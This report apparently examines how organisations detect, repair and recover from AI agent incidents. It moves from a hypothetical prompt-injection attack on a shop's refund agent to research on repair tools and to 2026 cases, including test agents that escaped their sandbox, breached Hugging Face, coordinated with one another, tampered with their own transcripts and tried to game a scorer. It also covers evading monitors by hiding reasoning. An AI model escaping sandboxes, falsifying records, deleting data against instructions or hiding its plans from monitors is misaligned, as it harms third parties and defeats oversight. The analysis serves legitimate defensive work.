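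Nian and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can provide all five properties, and they divide the mechanisms into three classes. Before deployment, software can inspect the agent's code for gaps, such as a tool that logs nothing ("detect"). While the agent runs, a control point can check each action and record the decision ("enforce"). After an incident, investigators can reconstruct events from the surviving records ("recover"), but they can't retrieve information that was never recorded.

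For "detect", a scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and most of the 617 involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan counted security flaws and did not measure missing records, so it is only indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to investigate.

The evidence for "enforce" is more useful to the shop. A control point called Aegis allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is little compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond. Even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, Aegis could still miss about 6% of real attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At the large retailer, which makes a million calls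 a day, that rate would cause 12,000 interruptions a day.

To test "recover", Nian and colleagues used a method that hides a statistical signal in an agent's choice of words. If several agents write a document together and the logs disappear, an investigator who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

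Its agent-level attribution score fell sharply, to between 21% and 24%, in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers. Other methods scored 0% to 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the score is no better than chance if it is simply the share of correct answers. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the measure was stricter than that, but the result is still a weak basis for blaming a particular agent.

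The method also works only if someone built the signal into the agents beforehand. It can't reconstruct a refund or a database lookup that left no text, check whether an action broke a rule, or repair a log that someone altered. Nian and colleagues present it as a fallback for when logs are missing, not a replacement for them. They acknowledge that all three sets of evidence come from their own tools and that they have not yet fully investigated a deployed system. For a shop with one agent, sending complete records to a separate account would be cheaper and would answer more of the questions.

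## How is the cause removed, and when can the agent restart?

By breakfast the shop's developer has read the traces, and the agent is still paused. Deleting the 14 emails and the false policy takes a minute. If she restarts the agent after doing only that, another email from the attacker could work, because the model may still treat a customer's text as an instruction from the shop.

The SQL injection flaw behind the Heartland breach was similar but much easier to repair. Programmers fix such a flaw by rewriting the line of code so that the database always treats anything a visitor types into the form as data, never as a command. Patching is routine enough that CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US agencies a playbook for vulnerabilities separate from the one for incidents.

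A model's tendency to obey emails comes from billions of learned numbers, not from a line of code that the team could remove. The agent also needs some of this behaviour, since it has to act on what customers write. The team therefore has to change something around the model or change the model as a whole.

### Six possible repairs

| Repair | What it removes | What may remain | What it may break |
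|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The agent's ability to take the harmful action | The model's tendency to attempt it | Legitimate tasks that need the same access |
| New guardrail | Inputs or actions that match the rule | Reworded attacks and other routes | Harmless requests that resemble the attack |
| Cleaned memory or documents | The planted text | Copies of it, and notes the agent based on it | Useful entries that go with it |
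| Changed instructions | The failure in most runs | The same failure under other wording | Answers to unrelated questions |
| Retraining | Part of the tendency itself | Rare or hidden triggers | Skills the model had before |
| Different model | Weaknesses specific to the old model | Weaknesses that both models share | Anything the team tuned to the old model |

Narrowing the agent's permissions is the most dependable repair because the limits apply no matter what the model writes. For example, the harness could refuse any refund until a staff member has seen a photograph of the damage. A hidden paragraph might still get the model to request a refund, but the request would fail. However, honest customers would wait longer for their refunds.

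A guardrail can be more specific. For example, before passing an email to the model, the harness could remove any text that a human reader can't see. This would stop the 14 emails, but the attacker could write the same paragraph in black, or put it in a photograph if the model reads images. Perry, O'Connor and other Google engineers point out in their chapter *Recovery and Aftermath* that security attacks need different handling from ordinary outages, particularly when the attacker is still active. When refunds from the shop stop arriving, the attacker will know to try another method.

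Deleting the false policy is not enough to clean the agent's memory, because the agent may have summarised the policy in another note or repeated it in replies to customers, which it will read again when they write back. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, found that 31 of 34 attacks on memory and stored documents take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted text. The shop's agent could therefore behave well for weeks after a restart, until a customer's question makes it retrieve a note that everyone missed. The developer can use the traces to find every entry the agent wrote while the false policy was in its context. Alternatively, she can restore the memory as it was before the first email, but she will lose the genuine notes made since.

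Changing the agent's instructions is quick and easy. The shop could add that its refund policy never changes by email, and the model would usually comply, though nothing would force it to. A team can also change what the agent consults. After Replit's coding agent deleted a database and wrongly told a user that he couldn't restore it, the company made the agent search Replit's documentation, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). That corrected the false answer but did nothing to prevent another deletion.

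Only the provider can retrain a model that the shop rents. Retraining can weaken a tendency across many wordings at once, but the provider has to rely on tests to check the result because nobody can read it like a patched line of code. Retraining may also leave a deliberately planted weakness in place. Truong-Le and colleagues rate further training on clean data as only limited protection against a backdoor in an agent's model. Switching to a different model is faster for the shop, but the team has to repeat all its tests.

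### Undoing the damage

Removing the cause doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The backup company Rubrik sells a tool called Agent Rewind that tracks an agent's changes to files, databases and settings and lets staff roll them back. According to Blocks and Files' *Rubrik adds rogue AI agent action rewind protection* (2025), such a tool can reverse only the changes it has recorded, and only if the agents cooperate and their actions are observable. The team also has to identify a clean earlier state and keep the agent from making the same changes again. A Rubrik manager told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo.

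It makes more sense to use the traces to correct the 14 affected orders than to restore the shop's whole order database from a backup made before the attack, because restoring it would erase the genuine orders placed since then. The payment company can cancel the refunds it is holding. If the warehouse has already posted replacement kettles, the shop can only ask for them back. The shop would have no way to retrieve customers' addresses if the agent had emailed them to a stranger.

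### Regression tests and replays

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Because the shop's agent behaves differently from run to run, the developer has to compare success rates. Her tests should include the attack and variations on it, genuine refund requests, and unrelated tasks such as changing a delivery address.

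Suppose that, in tests with a fake refund tool, the hidden paragraph worked in 30 of 100 runs before the repair and in none of 100 afterwards. The repair clearly helps, although the paragraph could still work as often as 3% of the time. If the agent also approved 96 of 100 genuine claims before the repair but only 80 afterwards, the shop would be refusing one in six of the honest customers it used to pay. A smaller fall, from 96 to 93, could easily be chance, and it would take more runs to tell whether the repair had caused it.

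She can also replay the incident against the new controls by feeding the recorded tool requests to the repaired harness, with the payment company disconnected. The agent issued 24 refunds in the hour before the alarm, so a good rule should reject the 14 improper requests and accept the ten genuine ones. If the rule is ordinary code, the result will be the same every time, because the replay doesn't run the model.

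However, a recording doesn't change in response to the new controls. When a rule rejects a refund, a live agent might split the amount or try another tool, but the recording continues with the original next step. It also contains only the attacks that happened, so a filter that searches for the exact hidden paragraph would pass the replay but fail as soon as the attacker reworded that paragraph. The developer should therefore also run the live agent in an isolated copy of the system, using variations of the attack that the author of the guardrail hasn't seen.

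### Conditions for restarting

NIST, NSA and CISA deal with restarting in practice 7, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". By this stage the operator should have rebuilt any compromised environments and closed the routes by which the agent could regain access, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. According to National Law Review, practice 7 then includes these steps:

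- Rebuild the system from verified baselines, which are trusted copies of the model weights, harness code, container images (packaged software environments) and tool settings.
- Patch the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can.
- Check that the monitors, logs, limits on network access, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions all work.
- Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying its trajectory.
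- Document the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts, and prepare an after-action report.

A baseline has to be from before the incident began, which may be long before the alarm. The shop's alarm went off at 02:00, but if the false policy entered the agent's memory two days before, last night's backup contains it. The shop can't inspect or rebuild a rented model, so it has to ask the provider to confirm which version the shop is using. It can check the rest itself, for instance by triggering the refund alarm on purpose and using the off switch.

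The remaining risk is easier to accept if the possible loss is capped. If the harness allows no more than €500 of refunds a night without staff approval, an attacker who gets past the repair can take at most €500 before morning. The owner can weigh that against what she would lose by keeping the agent off. A note that "some risk of prompt injection remains" would help her much less with that decision.

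Conventional recovery has similar requirements. SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* covers recovery from malware that locks a company's files until the company pays. Staff restore the systems in an isolated "clean room" and record which backup passed scanning, where they tested it, and the integrity check results. A message that the backup job succeeded doesn't count as proof. SC Media also suggests a period of extra logging before high-value systems return to full service.

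This staged return suits agents particularly well because tests can only estimate how often they fail. For the first week, the shop's agent could draft refunds for staff to approve. It could then handle one email in ten without approval, and return to full service if its refunds stay at the usual level. SC Media also recommends repeating recovery tests when critical systems change, not just once a year, and Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation for audits.

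### Incidents during training

Practice 7 requires "training-safe recovery" from incidents that occur while a developer is training a model. National Law Review describes this as recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later adverse activity harder to detect.

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent solves a coding task by breaking out of its isolated environment and copying the answer. If this attempt keeps its high score, training will make break-outs more likely. The developer can exclude the attempt from training and, if training has already used it, return to an earlier checkpoint.

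Penalising the agent for planning to break out of its environment can train it to hide the plan. If the developer lowers the score whenever a monitor finds such a plan in the agent's reasoning, the agent can avoid the penalty by staying in its environment or by breaking out without writing down the plan. Both earn the same score, so training may produce an agent that still breaks out but no longer sets off the monitor. The developer could reduce this risk by closing the hole in the environment and keeping at least one monitor out of the scoring.

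A deployer that trains a model on its own records could make a related mistake. If the shop trained on the conversations that customers rated highest, the 14 fraudulent ones might well be among them, since the attacker got what they asked for.

### AIR, an automated response

Most of these steps take people hours or days. In *AIR*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested whether an agent could do much of the work itself within seconds. The software, also called AIR, makes an agent check for incidents after each step, repair any damage and write a guardrail against a repeat.

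People give AIR a set of rules written mostly in ordinary language. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file that lists the computer's users into an unprotected folder. The relevant rule has three parts:

| Part | Purpose | Copied-file rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Names the tool that activates the rule | The tool that runs Python code |
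| Check | Describes the incident | A sensitive file is now in an unprotected directory |
| Remediate | Lists the containment and recovery steps | Delete the copy, then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed |

When the agent uses the named tool, it checks its environment, the latest result and some of its recent history to decide whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent uses its own tools to carry out the listed steps, and AIR tells it to end the original task. AIR then collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the state of the environment and the check, and the agent uses them to write a guardrail. From then on, the guardrail is applied to the agent's plans before the agent acts. In the copied-file case, it blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders.

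This guardrail would block an agent from copying a harmless system file, such as a list of time zones, but it might miss an agent that opens the sensitive file and saves the contents under a new name.

### Results

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 for every agent. They took 750 coding tasks, 250 tasks for a simulated household robot and 210 tasks for a web-browsing agent from published benchmarks. They wrote 25 rules for the coding agent, 31 for the robot and 24 for the browser agent. They then excluded tasks that the agent refused or failed to carry out, since these caused no incident. The counts below are totals across all categories, and the percentages are shares of all incidents.

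| | Coding | Household robot | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122, all in the 7 categories where repair applied | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Effective guardrail | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Time to check | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Time to repair | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
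| Time to write a guardrail | 49.3 seconds | 94.0 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The robot took about 31 seconds on average to check for an incident and repair it, while the shop's developer needed five minutes just to disable the refund tool. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with conventional dwell times, which cover whole breaches rather than single steps.

AIR also slows down safe work, because the agent has to stop and check even when nothing is wrong. The time for safe robot tasks rose from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds (44%), and the time for safe browser tasks rose from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds (40%). Xiao and colleagues give no figure for the coding agent, which would trigger checks constantly because it runs code at almost every step. They suggest using a lightweight filter to skip unnecessary checks, or having a smaller model check each step in parallel.

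AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate on robot tasks could still be as high as 6%. The browser result is weaker evidence because the agent completed only 8 of the 35 tasks and may have failed the others before doing much that could trigger a rule.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the rules, and used them without corrections. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three human-written rules, and sample tasks from the benchmarks. The rules GPT-5 wrote detected 85% of coding incidents, 96% of robot incidents and 89% of browser incidents. Repairs succeeded in 89% of cases for the robot and 85% for the browser agent. Guardrails succeeded in 90% to 91% of cases for all three agents.

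Some of the machine-written rules were too narrow. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave might miss other metal objects. Others were too vague to identify a specific danger, and some proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to review the rules before use. I expect a shop's own rules to need the same review, since its staff can't test them on hundreds of labelled incidents.

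### Removing parts of AIR

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of AIR to test whether each one mattered. Without the written repair steps, the agent had to work out its own response. The robot's repair rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%, and repairs took about 30% longer. The browser comparison probably favours AIR somewhat too much, because the percentages match 43 of 44 incidents with the steps and 36 of 47 without them. If the 43 repairs were counted against all 47 incidents in the main test, AIR's rate would be 91%. The gap is still large, and it supports writing containment steps in advance, as Saul recommends for human responders.

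The guardrails were tested on 100 coding tasks, 100 robot tasks and 50 browser tasks, all run three times, with the guardrails kept from one round to the next.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails stopped 54 coding incidents, so each must cover more than one task. But the agents repeated the same tasks in every round, so this was closer to a replay than a test on new incidents. The tasks were also all risky, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The test therefore doesn't measure how much legitimate work the guardrails would prevent.

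### How far the results apply

The researchers wrote AIR's rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk, so the detection rates measure how well an agent recognises the kinds of incident they already expected. At the shop, AIR would catch the false refund policy only if somebody had already written a rule that covered it.

Repair did not apply in 18 of the 25 coding categories. Those 18 account for 445 of the 567 incidents, so the perfect repair rate for coding covers only about a fifth of the incidents. Xiao and colleagues say repair did not apply because the harm was irreversible. This is convincing for sensitive files that the agent has posted online, but less so for a faulty search pattern in a program, which the agent could presumably rewrite.

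The same model also acts, decides whether its action caused an incident, repairs the damage and writes the guardrail. If the shop's agent has come to believe, because of a hidden instruction, that refunds are now available on request, it may conclude that its refunds were proper. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest sending cases to a person or a separate checker when the agent reports low confidence. That wouldn't help when the agent is wrong but reports high confidence. A separate model without tools would be a safer judge, as it would be in an investigation.

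People judged manually whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. One row of the results is hard to explain. For code that omits a default case, the paper lists 30 incidents, 19 detections and 25 effective guardrails, even though AIR writes a guardrail only after it detects an incident. Xiao and colleagues say that detections were low because the agent often didn't produce the bug, but then those tasks shouldn't count as incidents. Excluding the six unexplained guardrails would lower the coding agent's rate only from 94% to 93%.

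AIR is good evidence that agents can quickly clean up after foreseen, reversible incidents in a test environment. A cautious deployer could use it to make repairs that a person has approved in advance and draft guardrails for a person to test. Letting it activate guardrails unsupervised would be riskier, because an attacker might stage incidents that lead it to block honest customers.

### Few studies of repair

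AIR is unusual in testing repair at all. For their review, Truong-Le and colleagues collected 98 papers, security advisories and other technical sources available by July 2026. They identified 452 safeguards and sorted them by purpose:

| Type | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Input checks, lists of approved tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Scanners, monitoring of tool calls | 141 | 31.2% |
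| Containment | Isolation, least privilege | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Memory clean-up, replacing an agent | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying affected users | 2 | 0.4% |

The boundaries between these types are uncertain, since the two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type in only 69% of the cases they could compare before resolving their differences. But even if there were three times as many corrective and recovery safeguards as they counted, these would make up only about 11% of the total.

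The numbers also reflect what researchers study, which may differ from what companies do. Response teams already use backups, replacement keys and older software versions to recover, but researchers writing about attacks on agents may have no reason to discuss them. The review leaves out ordinary model errors, so it would not count a fix for the dangerous kettle advice.

Evidence that the safeguards work is limited for every type. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but the sources had tested only 278. They rated the protection as strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Deleting a malicious file may leave its effects in the agent's memory or credentials, or in other agents connected to it, so they recommend more research on cleaning poisoned memory, rolling back software and measuring how long repairs take.

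## How well did responses to real AI incidents work?

Tests like AIR's leave out much of what goes wrong in a real response, such as an alert that nobody takes seriously. To compare real cases, it helps to ask when each incident started, when someone detected it, when they contained it, when they told the people it harmed, and when the system went back into use.

### Failures in deployed products

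In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded, partly from users' feedback, that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's written instructions as a partial fix. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

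Like the dangerous kettle advice, this fault came from a model update and involved no attacker. OpenAI fixed it about four days after release. A yearly audit could not have examined a model only a few days old, but OpenAI's own checks before release also failed. None of them measured flattery, a gap that an auditor reading the list of tests might have noticed. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because test scores and trial users' reactions were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

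In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. Within days Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologized publicly and announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This is a better repair than making the agent search the documentation, because it removes the agent's access to live data. An auditor could have found the cause without running the agent, by checking which databases it could reach.

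A case at Meta is less well documented. According to Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026), an internal agent answered a technical question on a staff forum without being told to. An employee followed the advice, and for two hours engineers had access to systems that should have been closed to them. If this account is right, limits on the agent's credentials would not have helped, because a person carried out the harmful step.

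### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and was not supposed to reach the internet, but all could install software from a shared internal package store.

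A technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several signs of trouble before the breach:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package store | An internal team noticed some disallowed access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
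| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the store unavailable | Responders found that agents had administrator control, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store | Responders did not discover this until the investigation that followed an alert on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. Detection worked on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders received an alert and correctly found that agents were leaving each other messages in the store and using it to reach other parts of the network. The mistake was letting the run continue. Target's security team had similarly received alerts about its attackers and not acted on them.

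The response on 5 July was better. Within a day, responders had taken the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The rebuilt store went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known routes blocked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that afternoon, but an agent reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July.

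Replaying the first incident would probably have given false reassurance, because the agents looked for new routes. Before resuming the full set of tests, OpenAI needed to run a few live agents against the rebuilt store while somebody watched for any outside connection.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server processed a dataset that an agent had built to extract secrets, and returned some of the company's own credentials. By the afternoon the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that work together.

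According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut the attackers' network access. By then the agents had been inside for about 58 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* adds that they rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one route, so closing routes one at a time was not enough.

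Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security alerts and connected several signals. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) adds that the system rated the signals as less serious than they were and did not alert the people on call, which caused a delay. Noze instead attributes the delay to a failure to connect the signals. ZenML's explanation fits better with Hugging Face's account, in which the model did connect them, and with the company's fix, which ensures that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

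Once staff were involved, they shut down the component the agents had exploited, rebuilt the compromised servers, and replaced credentials, including some in clusters the agents had not entered. That precaution was worthwhile because the agents had disguised the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so a team that replaced only those would have left the rest usable.

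The investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though it had expected the work to take days. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. The shop could likewise agree in advance which model would read its traces and test it on an old attack.

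In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. The agents did not alter any public models or datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after it ended and before anyone had identified the attacker. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped its laboratory.

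### How OpenAI discovered its role

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about something else: agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, according to the log that OpenAI published, the agents did the following:

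- At 14:43, they stole access tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets.
- At 15:59, they took control of the machine underneath their isolated environment.
- At 16:48, they created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.
- At 17:34, they solved an ExploitGym task.

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. This is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring alone had not connected its agents to the breach. The connection was made when the two companies exchanged information, nine days after the agents first got in. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public the next day.

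Stopping the tests did not contain every copy of the model. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack. By 23 July staff reported having shut down all work involving that family of models. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, yet on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A complete inventory of model versions would have made that version easier to find at the start.

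OpenAI also suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The August repairs had therefore not closed every route out, although this time OpenAI found the escape itself.

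### A new rule for stopping

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's report exposes significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's monitors now read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

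Responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. If this rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, before any of the four events listed above. Most alarms are false, so the rule will also interrupt harmless work, which is easier to accept for a test than for a service with customers waiting.

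OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the assessment itself, after learning what the agents had done. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff who received an alert on 27 June did not stop the run.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

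They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Many recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that they wanted to steal the test answers. The agents could already calculate the codes they needed to pass, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained by the intended method. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

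The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were mainly focused on the scorer. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the investigators' specific example makes their finding hard to dismiss. All the alterations they found were small tests, though they could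 not rule out having missed better-disguised ones. The tampering is another reason to compare transcripts with records from other systems.

Their work has important limits. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They knew that harsh findings could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but the investigators did not verify OpenAI's account of the response.

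### Could an audit have found the causes?

The breach had several causes, and a competent auditor could have found some of them beforehand. The judgements below benefit from hindsight.

| Cause | Could an audit have found it? |
|---|---|
| An access tool at Hugging Face had administrator rights over many clusters by mistake | Yes, by listing every account with such rights |
| Hugging Face kept powerful keys where a compromised program could read them | Yes, by reviewing the configuration |
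| Hugging Face's dataset processing had exploitable flaws | Perhaps, with a penetration test |
| Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package store | Yes, by reviewing the credentials |
| The package store had flaws that nobody knew about | Unlikely |
| Agents used the store to exchange messages | Only by reading records of their work |
| OpenAI lacked clear rules on who should stop a run, and when | Yes, by auditing the response plan or rehearsing it |
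| Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible | Yes, since the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be |

Noze argues that three ordinary mistakes in handling identities and keys did more than the unknown software flaws to turn the intrusion into a serious incident. The excessive administrator rights came from a years-old line of configuration. Annual auditors would have had several chances to find it, but they would have had to check privileged accounts specifically. Heartland's assessors also had several chances to find a flaw that was about eight years old, and they missed it.

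Auditing would have helped less with what the agents did once they were running. The message board did not exist until the agents created it, and after OpenAI rebuilt the store, the agents created another in a different form. Only someone watching the agents at work could have found either one.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, its competitor Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. All three were connected with the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that runs such evaluations. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating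 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

The earliest incidents took place in April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic found them only after 21 July, so at least one had gone undetected for 82 days or more. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-in. Without the review, these incidents might never have been discovered.

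This result supports auditing, though not periodic auditing. A systematic search of old records found breaches that neither Anthropic's monitoring nor most of the victims had detected, but the search was prompted by an event at another company rather than a schedule. It was possible only because Anthropic still had transcripts from April. A company that deleted its records after 60 days would have had nothing to search.

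An earlier audit could probably have found the cause too. The Anadolu Agency describes the evaluations as misconfigured. Before each set of tests, someone could spend a few minutes trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. If the site loaded, that would be a clear reason not to start the tests. A capable agent might still get out of an environment that passed this check, as OpenAI learned in July.

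Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The review looked for a particular kind of event in a particular kind of test, so this isn't a general rate of misbehaviour. A small audit sample would very likely have missed all three incidents, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to TechRadar.

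The 84-day gap includes both the time OpenAI took to find the incident and any delay in reporting it, so it is not a dwell time. OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents could break into outside systems, and 52 of the 84 days came after that date. It was searching the records of millions of past runs then, which could explain a slow discovery. The government learned of the breach only days before logs of it would typically expire.

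### From test environments to deployed agents

Most of these 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, where some conditions were unusual. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and were working on tasks that required hacking, some of which were impossible. The main research model was trained to be persistent, and some agents had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can give them. So the shop's refund agent is very unlikely to break into another company.

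In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. A separate model that reviews an agent's riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself. If customers ran a hundred times as many comparable tasks, a hundredfold reduction would leave the expected number of compromises unchanged.

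The response failures apply better to deployed systems, because they depended little on what the agents were doing. A deployer could also share one credential among many agents, leave the person on call unsure whether to stop a service, restart after closing only the known route, or overlook a running copy. Hugging Face's side of the case is direct evidence about deployed systems, since its servers were in normal use and its staff were responding to a real attack.

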